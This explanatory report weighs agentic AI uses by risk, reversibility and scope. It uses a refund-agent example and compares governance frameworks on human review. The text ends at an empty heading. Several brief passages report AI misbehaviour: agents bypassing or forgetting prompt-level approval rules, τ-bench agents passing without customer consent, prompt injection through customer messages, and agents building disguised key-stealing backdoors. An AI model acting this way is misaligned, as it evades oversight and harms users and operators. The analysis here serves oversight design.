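# Agentic AI use cases by risk, reward and scope of impact, and whether human review makes automation safer

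## What agents do, what their scope of impact is, and how humans oversee them

An AI agent is software that plans and acts over several steps, using software tools to pursue a goal a person has set. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, but most definitions share these features. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that runs a chatbot. Organisations use them to answer customers, write and release code, update records and make payments.

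A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs something from a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent only if it lets a language model control what happens next. An agent's mistake can therefore take effect before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's mistake mostly does harm when someone acts on it.

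Organisations usually respond to this by having a person approve actions or check results. Whether that person makes the automation safer is an empirical question, but the terms in that question have several meanings, and a worked example helps to distinguish them.

### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at a mock online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One language model acts as the agent and has 15 tools for working on the shop's database, while a second model plays the customer. A tool is a function that the agent calls by name, filling in a few fields. Seven of the tools write to the database and the other eight don't change it. The tool for returns has three fields: the order number, the items, and the payment method that should receive the refund.

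*LedgerAgent* (2026) traces one case from a later version of this test. A customer who has received two tablets wants to return the more expensive one and have the money refunded to a credit card. The agent finds the order and offers to refund the tablet's price, $989.70, to the customer's Mastercard, and the customer agrees. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile.

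In the test, the return tool only changes the order's status to "return requested". A real shop also has to refund the customer, so the table below adds a call to a payment processor and a closing email.

| Step | Tool call | Access | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | None | The customer's message | Nothing to undo |
| Identify the customer | Look up the account by email, or by name and postcode | Read | Nothing to undo |
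| Find the order | Look up items, prices and payment method | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Decide on the refund | None | None | Yes, until the agent acts on the decision |
| File the return | Return tool | Write, in the shop's own database | Yes, staff can reset the status |
| Pay the refund | Payment processor | Write, outside the shop | Rarely, and at a cost |
| Confirm to the customer | Send an email | Write, outside the shop | No, only a correction can follow |

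The agent goes wrong while deciding, a step with no tool call in it. The error costs money only at the payment.

Merchants have limited options for canceling a refund. Stripe, a large payment processor, gives them "a very short window" to cancel from its dashboard, according to its help page *Canceling a refund*. Software is more restricted, since Stripe's *Cancel a refund* says a program can cancel only refunds that are waiting for some action by the customer. Refunds made through Checkout.com, another processor, can't be canceled, according to its page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* Checkout.com may be able to reverse a refund on request once it has cleared. If it can't, the merchant can charge the customer's card again after warning the customer. Saying that a refund "cannot be undone" is therefore shorthand, because the shop might get the money back, but trying takes staff time,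 annoys the customer and may not work.

In the *LedgerAgent* trace, a software check blocked the wrong refund. It compared the proposed return with the facts the agent had already looked up, then sent the reason for the block back to the model so that it could correct the payment method. No employee took part, and the customer, the only human involved, said yes to the wrong action.

### Action-space, autonomy and scope of impact

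An agent's action-space is the set of actions it is able to take. Its tools and its permissions on those tools fix that set. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, and not a person or a fixed procedure, decides what to do next. People often run the two together, since an agent that can do a lot tends to be one that somebody has left alone to do it. But they vary independently, and the refund agent can occupy all four corners:

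| | Small action-space | Large action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Reads orders only; a clerk chooses each complaint and each lookup | Can file returns, pay refunds and change addresses; every write waits for a clerk |
| High autonomy | Reads orders only; works through the inbox unattended and leaves recommendations | Has the same writing tools; settles complaints from start to finish without approval |

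Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also distinguish an agent's powers from its autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background without supervision, has few powers and a lot of autonomy. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require even a very capable model with many tools to consult its user before each action.

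An organisation can therefore take the payment tool away from the agent, or leave it in place and require a person to approve its use. Required approval only works if the software enforces it. The retail rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, require the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it, but this requirement is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Yao and colleagues point out that in *τ-bench* an agent could issue a return without confirmation and still pass, because the test scores the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. IMDA prefers human approval enforced by system-level controls, since an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

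Four more terms describe what is at stake when an agent acts. Likelihood is the probability that a given harm occurs, and severity is how bad that harm would be. Reversibility is whether an action's effects can be undone, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Scope of impact is how far the effects can reach, in people, systems, money and time. The wrong tablet refund has a narrow scope because it affects one customer and involves less than a thousand dollars. If the agent misreads the policy and applies that reading to every return over a holiday weekend, the scope is hundreds of times larger, even though each error is no more severe. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds would reduce the scope, but it wouldn't make any individual decision more accurate.

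### In the loop, on the loop, and out of it

*Key terms*, the glossary of the Australian government's standard for AI in public services, defines three degrees of human involvement in ways most writers would recognise. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. For an agent, this means that an action takes effect only after a person approves it, and the point where the agent must stop and wait is an approval gate. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system is "fully automated", meaning it runs and decides without human interaction.

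In an example of on-the-loop operation from the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), a bank's system blocks suspicious transactions and an analyst can review and reverse the blocks. This suits the task because a block is easy to lift. An analyst overseeing the refund agent in the same way could do much less, because the money has usually gone by the time they notice a bad refund. A fully automated refund agent may still have auditors who read a sample of its cases a month later, but their work can only improve future refunds.

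People use "human in the loop" far more loosely than the Australian definition allows. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to guidance, correction of errors and final decisions alike. *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises the phrase for not specifying who the human is, what that person needs to know, and whether they can overrule the system or only report a problem.

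One of the three jobs is approving single actions. The agent proposes to refund $989.70 to the Mastercard, and a person accepts or rejects the refund before any money moves. This is the only one of the three that reliably comes before the irreversible step, but how well it works depends heavily on what the approver knows. The tablet customer knew which tablet to send back but had no reason to know the shop's refund rule. A clerk would need to see the original payment method on the same screen as the proposal. A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic offers this in its coding agent because a task can involve dozens of actions and users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. However, the person then decides before the agent has discovered most of the facts. "Look up the order and refund the tablet" sounds like a reasonable plan, but it doesn't show which payment method the agent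 will refund.

People also review finished work, such as a drafted reply, a completed code change or the day's list of refunds. If the work takes effect only after the review, as with unreleased code, the review acts as one large approval gate. If the refunds have already gone out, the reviewer can look for patterns and try to recover money. A result can also look right even though the agent reached it in the wrong way. For example, if an agent files a correct return without the customer's consent, the database entry is the same as if the customer had agreed.

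The remaining job is monitoring a running system, where a person follows many conversations at once through alerts and totals and can pause the agent. In the most autonomous arrangement that Feng and colleagues describe, the user can read the activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch. Monitoring can limit the scope of impact but does little about individual errors. A monitor would probably never notice one misdirected tablet refund, but might well notice that refunds per hour had tripled.

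A person can fail at any of these jobs. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions with less checking than the evidence warrants. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check approval requests less carefully after answering many of them, most of them harmless.

### What it means to reduce risk

The case for a human reviewer is intuitive. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call the person who approves an agent's output a "reliability backstop", and argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. That is right if the backstop catches a good share of the 10%. Three quantities decide whether it does. The detection rate is the share of the automated system's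 errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Residual error is the share of cases still wrong after review. Writing *e* for the agent's error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false override rate, residual error *r* is

$$r = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

In a hypothetical example, the refund agent decides 60 of 1,000 cases wrongly. A clerk reviews every case, catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. This leaves 30 of the agent's errors and adds about 9 new ones, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 60 to about 39.

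But if the same clerk would get 30 wrong handling complaints without an agent, then the agent with its reviewer is worse than the human alone. In a third arrangement, software checks every refund against the payment rule and the clerk spends the saved time on unusual or expensive cases. If that leaves 20 wrong, then reviewing everything is also worse than the best available arrangement. Whether human review reduces errors therefore depends on what it is compared with, since it does in the first comparison but not in the other two.

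The relevant comparison depends on who is deciding. A company that already runs an unattended agent should compare automation with human review to the automation alone. A company considering replacing its clerks should compare it to the clerks working alone. A regulator considering a rule that every refund needs a human signature should compare that rule to the best arrangement possible with the same money and hours. This last comparison is the hardest to measure because someone has to build the alternative first.

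Whether review helps also depends on how accurate the agent is. If the agent's errors fall from 60 to 10 per 1,000 and the clerk's habits stay the same, the clerk now removes 5 errors and adds about 10, so review raises the total to about 15. A real clerk's habits may well change as the agent improves, in either direction. Feng and colleagues allow for cases where a user's intervention degrades a result the agent would have got right, for instance because the material is too complex for the user to follow.

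All of this counts errors, and risk is a different quantity. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard formula from safety engineering:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Risk here is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A violation is a breach of one of the task's rules, such as charging the wrong amount. Severity is 0.25 for a mild violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of its tasks has a risk of 0.01. An agent that commits a severe one in 2% of its tasks has a risk of 0.02, twice as high even though it commits half as many violations. The scale is coarse because it treats the worst violations as only four times as bad as the mildest, and real losses vary far more.

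The researchers applied the measure to 15 models on 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, using a language model to judge violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. The researchers keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average, reasoning that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

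The same caution applies to the person checking the agent. A reviewer who catches 95 refunds that are each $10 too high, but approves one that is $5,000 too high, has removed 99% of the errors but only about 16% of the loss.

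## How frameworks rate agentic uses by harm and benefit

Reviewers have limited time, so an organisation has to decide which of its agent's actions a person should check. Governments, cloud companies and researchers have published frameworks for making that decision. In most of them, the organisation rates a proposed use by the harm it could do, and the rating determines how much a person has to be involved. If the rating is inaccurate, reviewers spend their time on the wrong actions.

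### Singapore's ten risk factors

The Singapore government's framework, now at version 1.5 (May 2026, updated in June), is the main example here because IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, not for AI in general. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact (its word for severity) and lists five factors that affect each. The last column applies them to the refund agent from the previous section.

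| Factor | Affects | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Little tolerance for error; many or critical processes depend on the agent | Handles money |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions | Reads names, addresses and payment methods |
| Access to external systems | Impact | The agent can leak data to outside services or overload them | Calls a payment processor |
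| Scope of actions | Impact | Write access; a wide range of tools | Several writing tools, plus payments |
| Reversibility | Impact | Changes that are hard to undo | The return is easy to undo, the payment isn't |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent uses its own judgement instead of a set procedure | Has a written policy but chooses its own steps |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | More steps, and more analysis at each step | Several lookups and a rule to interpret |
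| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | The agent reads material from untrusted sources | Reads messages from strangers |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The organisation can't see or control much of the agent | Depends on who built it |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact or form feedback loops | A single agent |

External systems appear twice because harm can go in both directions. The agent can leak customers' data to an outside service, and an outsider can attack the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a customer's complaint.

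IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a database change can be hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

The list has no weights, points or formula, so two careful teams could agree on every row for the refund agent and still disagree on whether its overall risk is medium or high. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the residual risk, the risk left after its controls, is tolerable. It also says that a deterministic workflow, in which ordinary software follows fixed steps, suits some tasks better than an agent does. The shop's rule about payment methods is a good candidate for such a workflow, as the software check in the tablet case showed.

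IMDA then suggests approval gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything the user has chosen to approve personally, such as purchases above a certain amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. If the shop took that literally, a clerk would have to approve every refund and every confirmation email, which is everything the agent does outside the shop. Yet IMDA also warns that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale and can cause automation bias and alert fatigue. Sorting actions by type identifies the dangerous ones but doesn't reduce their number, so a busy shop would still need some kind of threshold.

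### How one company sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells an agent platform. Dayos used the platform to replace its own ticketing system. An agent now reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

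| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket | The requester confirms the proposal; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer approves the fix before the agent makes it |
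| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing | Do the work |

These figures all come from Dayos, which has a product to sell. Dayos also reports that the replacement took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates for the agent or the system it replaced, so the case shows how a company can divide up the work but not whether the division is safe.

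Some placements are debatable. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission modifications are in Tier 3, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission. Dayos may have meant only routine requests for Tier 1. A password reset is "fully reversible" because the company can reset the password again, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, the company can't take back what the impostor has already read. The requester's confirmation is also a weak check, because an employee who asks for access they shouldn't have will confirm that they want it. The customer with the two tablets was in a similar position.

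Dayos considers production deployments too risky for autonomous execution at present, so Tier 3 keeps the agent away from them entirely. Dayos could have had an engineer approve each deployment, as in Tier 2, but it apparently doesn't regard that approval as enough protection when a mistake would be severe and hard to undo. Many frameworks instead require human approval when the stakes are high.

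### Rating the decision: Singapore's 2020 matrix and Canada's levels

Singapore's earlier guidance, for AI in general, used far fewer factors. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, issued by the Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, has a four-cell matrix based on whether the probability and severity of harm are high or low. An organisation uses a decision's place in the matrix to choose between having a human in the loop, over the loop (the same as on the loop) or out of the loop. In the framework's example, an online shop that recommends food products automatically can leave humans out of the loop, because customers decide for themselves what to buy and a bad recommendation does little harm. DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop, Computer Weekly reported.

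The matrix is quick to use, but it leaves out much of what matters for an agent. Reversibility appears only in a footnote, as does whether a person can feasibly take part. PDPC's example of where a person can't is high-speed trading, which is too fast for anyone to keep up with.

Canadian federal departments have less discretion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. The resulting percentage places a system in one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then sets the requirements for each level. As the directive stood in April 2024, they included the following:

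| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | None required |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III |

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also covers systems that only support decision-making, even when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve the system's output.

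A points system is more consistent than a list of factors, but it has odd consequences. The 20 questions about impact carry 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for the 16 questions about data. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II, which requires no human involvement. Real systems would score some points in other areas, but such a system would need about 34 more to reach Level III. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer when they know less about it. They have to complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, which should fill some of these gaps.

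Mitigation can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, for example through consultation, audit trails and privacy protections, reduces its risk score by 15%. A system with 98 risk points (58%) would drop to about 83 (49%), moving from Level III to Level II, which doesn't require a human decision. That may be reasonable if the other measures work better than a human would. The directive includes no test of this and sets no standard for how many errors the human should catch. Its closest requirement is for training, which at Level IV means recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them.

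### Rating the agent: access and autonomy

PDPC and the Canadian government start from the decision and its consequences. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, starts from the agent. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines four "scopes" and illustrates each with meeting scheduling:

- In Scope 1, a person asks the agent to look through calendars, and the agent suggests times but can't book anything.
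- In Scope 2, the agent prepares the invitations and waits for approval before sending them.
- In Scope 3, the agent books a time without further approval once a person has asked it to.
- In Scope 4, the agent notices in the notes of one meeting that the participants agreed to meet again, and sends the invitations without anyone asking.

AWS considers Scope 4 the riskiest and recommends the strongest security controls there. The scale works well for meetings because the agent's powers and independence increase together, but this isn't always the case. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) criticizes AWS for merging whether an agent can make changes with how autonomous it is. His example is an agent that continuously searches a company's transactions for fraud. It starts its own investigations,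 like an agent in Scope 4, but can only read data and raise alerts, like one in Scope 1.

Huang proposes a grid with three levels of access and three levels of autonomy, similar to the distinction between action-space and autonomy in the previous section. This is an improvement, but he then assigns 1 to 3 points on each axis and multiplies them. The fraud agent scores 3 (1 for read-only access × 3 for high autonomy), while an agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2 (2 × 1). Yet Huang calls the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than an agent of the second kind. His formula contradicts his judgement because the points don't measure anything. There is no reason moving from low to high autonomy should triple the risk, or write access should double it.

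The five levels that Feng and colleagues propose describe the user's role while the agent works and don't rate harm. Their example is an agent that helps someone study the economic impact of generative AI. A user who is an *operator* plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives feedback and directions, but the agent does the planning and the work. The two levels above these are the *approver* and the *observer*. In IMDA's version of the levels, an agent with an approver stops only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database.

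The level is a design decision and doesn't measure how dangerous a use is, so an organisation would need to rate the risk by some other method before choosing one. Feng and colleagues do say the operator level suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, because an autonomous agent's mistakes could be particularly serious there.

### Adding verifiability and a track record

None of the schemes so far gives much weight to whether a reviewer could recognise a mistake. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, includes this among its four inputs. The team rates how well-defined the task is, how feasible it is to verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on this type of task. A matrix converts the ratings into one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In Tier 2, the AI produces the output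 and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In Tier 3, people check a sample, initially 20%. In Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits and people audit it periodically. A fifth category, "AI-restricted", keeps AI out of the task.

If a task is well-defined and easy to verify, and the AI has an established record on it, the task belongs in Tier 3 when errors would do little harm. When errors would do moderate or serious harm, it belongs in Tier 2, where a person reviews everything. A task whose output is hard to verify goes no higher than Tier 1, and if errors would also be serious, the team shouldn't use AI for it. When no available person can judge the output, Bara recommends better verification tools, such as automated testing, over "performative human review".

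A system's track record limits how quickly a task can move up the tiers. A system that has never done a certain type of task starts as "unproven", however capable it is elsewhere. A team should wait at least 3 work cycles before promoting a task from Tier 1 to Tier 2, 5 before Tier 3 and 8 before Tier 4. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without formal approval. Bara acknowledges that these numbers are reasoned estimates. The matrix also has gaps, such as the lack of a row for a well-defined and easily verified task on which the AI's record is only "emerging".

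Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also argue for considering verifiability. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, lists it among eleven characteristics of a task that someone might delegate. In their view, a task whose result is easy to validate, such as a mathematical proof, can be checked automatically, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They treat reversibility as a separate characteristic, which makes sense because a bank transfer can be easy to verify but hard to undo, while a draft strategy is hard to verify but easy to undo.

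### Four uses in two frameworks

AWS and Bara measure very different things, so their ratings can differ completely. Neither rates the four uses below, so the placements depend on the set-ups and assumptions in the table.

| Use and set-up | AWS | Assumptions for HAIF | HAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries: the agent starts after every meeting and emails a summary to the participants | Scope 4 | Well-defined, easy to verify, mature record, low consequences | Tier 4: periodic audit |
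| Refunds: the agent pays small refunds on request, without approval | Scope 3 | Well-defined, easy to verify, established record, medium consequences | Tier 2: a person reviews each one |
| Production deployment: the agent prepares a software release and an engineer approves it | Scope 2 | Well-defined, moderately easy to verify, established record, high consequences | Tier 1: a person does the work with AI support |
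| Recruitment shortlisting: a recruiter asks the agent to rank applications, then decides whom to interview | Scope 1 | Hard to verify, high consequences | AI-restricted |

An agent needs stronger controls at a higher AWS scope, but a team can relax its checks at a higher HAIF tier, so the two frameworks rank the uses in opposite orders. The meeting summaries need the most protection under AWS but only an occasional audit under HAIF. The shortlisting needs the least protection under AWS, while under HAIF the recruiter shouldn't use AI for it at all.

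The complete reversal comes partly from the set-ups, because a sensible organisation gives the most freedom to agents whose mistakes matter least. But the disagreement about shortlisting is real. AWS places it at the bottom because the agent can't change anything and a human makes the decision, but a read-only agent can still do harm when people act on its output. The recruiter probably reads only the applications near the top. If the agent wrongly ranks a good candidate 80th out of 100, the recruiter won't see the evidence of the mistake, and nobody will find out how that candidate would have done in the job.

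AWS's matrix is about security. An agent that reads the notes of every meeting and sends emails unprompted is an attractive target for an attacker, and HAIF's inputs don't capture that. An organisation that used only one of the frameworks would miss a serious problem that the other covers.

The ratings in the two middle rows depend on details. If automated tests made the release easy to verify, HAIF would move it from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and an engineer's approval would be enough. Dayos would still not let its agent work on the release. If the refund agent built a mature record, HAIF would move it to Tier 3, and a clerk would check only a sample.

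### How ratings can rank hazards wrongly

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, combining the measurements into a few categories causes errors. In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a quantitatively smaller hazard above a larger one. This happens because each cell covers a range of values, and two hazards just on either side of a boundary can get very different ratings.

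Suppose a company calls a probability high if it exceeds 10%, and a loss high if it exceeds $1,000:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Position in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900 | Low probability, low severity | $81 |
| B | 1% | $1,100 | Low probability, high severity | $11 |
| C | 11% | $100 | High probability, low severity | $11 |

A falls in the safest cell, although its expected loss is about seven times that of B or C. Such errors can be systematic. Cox showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when rare harms tend to be severe and frequent harms mild. Harms from agents plausibly follow this pattern, with many trivial mistakes and a few disasters. He also argued that typical matrices can unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many hazards share a rating.

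The matrix can reasonably be defended only if it gives severe harms special treatment, and some schemes do the opposite. Expected loss isn't the only thing that matters, because a company that could survive a hundred small losses but not one large one is right to worry more about the large one. A team that only wants to know which actions deserve a closer look also may not need a precise ranking.

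*For AI Developers*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, assesses an agent that checks facts by searching the web and an internal database. The team multiplies a score for impact by one for likelihood, each up to 5, and keeps only risks that score higher than 3 × 3. Six of the 35 risks on its list remain, mostly to do with prompt injection and unreliable information. That is a sensible result for a fact-checker that can't write to anything. Applied to a payment agent, though, the same rule would discard a rare error that empties the company's account before anyone discussed controls for it, because a risk with the maximum impact and the minimum likelihood scores only 5 × 1.

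Adding scores together causes a different problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial institutions, describe a read-only agent with 60 harmless search tools. A simple score that multiplies impact by autonomy and then adds points for each tool gives this agent 32, which they say would wrongly put it close to the top tier. By the same formula, an agent that warns the firm when trading limits are breached gets only 30.5. Their solution is to cap the points for tools and reduce their weight:

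$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

Here *I* is impact (1 to 10), *A* is autonomy (1 to 5), and *T* is the tool score (up to 20). The search agent now scores 9.2, in the lowest of three tiers.

The new formula has an unstated assumption that human review makes an agent safer. *A* is 5 if no person reviews individual actions and 1 if a person approves every action. The most dangerous agent in the proposal executes trades and scores 35.2, well above the top tier's minimum of 28.5. If a person had to approve each trade and nothing else changed, it would score 11.2 and fall in the lowest tier, which ends at 15.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj require tests against prompt injection for agents in the top tier, but only checks on the distribution of outputs for those in the lowest. Adding an approver would therefore exempt a trading agent from most of its testing, even if the approver never caught a bad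 trade.

IMDA's framework contains a milder version of the same assumption. It says an agent's autonomy depends partly on how much humans are involved, and it counts lower autonomy as a reason to expect fewer errors. An organisation that rates an agent with its approval gate in place has assumed that the gate works. It would be safer to rate the agent's risk as if nobody were checking it, then lower that rating only by the measured effect of review.

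### Small harms that add up

Most of these schemes rate a single action or decision, and few account for how often the agent repeats it. Suppose one agent pays 100,000 refunds a year, gets 1% of them wrong, and loses $40 on each mistake, which costs $40,000 a year. Another deploys software 200 times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of a failure that costs $100,000, so its expected cost is $20,000 a year. Almost any of the frameworks would rate the deployments as the more severe use. That is correct for a single action, since a deployment has an expected cost of $100 and a refund one of 40 cents, but over a year the refunds cost twice as much.

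Repetition also makes errors harder to notice. Nobody investigates a $40 loss, whereas a failed deployment gets everyone's attention.

PDPC's 2020 framework notes that some risks appear only at group level. Its example is a stock recommendation algorithm that leads many people to make the same trade at once, which makes the market more volatile even though each recommendation looks harmless. But the framework's matrix rates the harm from a decision to an individual or an organisation, so it has no obvious place for this risk. The Canadian tool does better in one respect, since it suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes or affect many clients. A simple remedy would be to multiply the expected loss per action by the number of actions per year, and to record the worst plausible single event separately.

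### Whether the ratings predict harm

None of these frameworks reports testing whether the uses it rates as riskier went on to cause more harm. Bara leaves field validation to future work. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their scheme in a simulation with 17 invented agents. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and included many case studies in its framework. This is good evidence that organisations can apply the framework, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

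Testing these frameworks would be difficult even with good records. An organisation puts its strongest controls on the uses it rates as most dangerous. If the controls work, those uses may cause less harm than the ones it rated as safe, and accurate ratings could appear wrong. Researchers would have to compare uses with the same rating but different controls, or count the attempts that the controls blocked as well as the harm that occurred. A more modest test would check whether several teams give the same use the same rating. The next section covers some data on the risk and autonomy of the actions that real agents take.

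### What happened to the benefits

IMDA tells organisations to weigh a use's risks against its benefits, but provides ten factors for assessing the risks and none for the benefits. PDPC tells them to weigh commercial objectives against risks, guided by their corporate values. In the Canadian questionnaire, departments explain why they want to automate and what clients would gain, but the benefits don't reduce the risk score. Dayos reports its savings on licences but didn't use them to set its tiers. HAIF comes closest to measuring a benefit, because it requires teams to estimate the total effort for a task, including validation. In Bara's invented example, a programming task falls from 8 units of effort to 5, including the time spent reviewing the AI's code.

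This imbalance is understandable, partly because regulators and security teams get blamed for harm but get little credit for productivity. Harm is also easier to assess in advance. An organisation can see from an agent's design that it has write access to a payment system, but the time the agent saves depends on how employees use it and how long the work took before. And a single scale for benefits would have to compare gains as different as faster refunds and better medical diagnoses.

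Leaving benefits out of a risk score still distorts decisions. A useful agent and a useless one with the same permissions get the same score. The score also omits the risk of not using the agent, although clerks and existing software make mistakes too. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, rejecting it because of its high score increases harm.

The omission matters for human review as well, because review has a cost. With *e* and *d* again standing for the agent's error rate and the reviewer's detection rate, let *L* be the average loss from an error and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. If the reviewer never spoils a correct decision, review is worth its cost when

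$$e \times d \times L > c$$

In the earlier example, the refund agent got 6% of its cases wrong and the clerk caught half of those errors. If each review costs $2 of the clerk's time and the average error loses $40, review prevents $1.20 of losses per refund and costs 80 cents more than it saves. Review would still look worthwhile under a framework that counts only harm, because it halves the losses. It breaks even when the average error loses about $67. The shop could set its approval threshold this way, but it would need to know the clerk's detection rate, and none of these frameworks requires measuring that before rating a use.

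## Where agents are used now, at what risk and with what return

The companies that sell AI models have the best records of what agents actually do, whereas the frameworks rate what an agent could do. Anthropic has published the most detailed risk figures cited here. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 to early 2026, taken from the service through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's model, Claude.

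Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score measured how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

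Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each accounted for a few percent at most. The vast majority of calls were low-risk. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Of all calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

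These are some of the clusters with high average risk or high average autonomy:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
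| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The most autonomous agents mostly did routine tasks. The backdoors are an exception, but Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. Anthropic also can't tell whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades. If someone did, a risk score of 2.2 looks too low, since a bad trade loses money and can't simply be undone. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, nor a list of factors like Singapore's ten, and the researchers treat the scores as comparisons between actions rather than as measurements.

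### What the averages leave out

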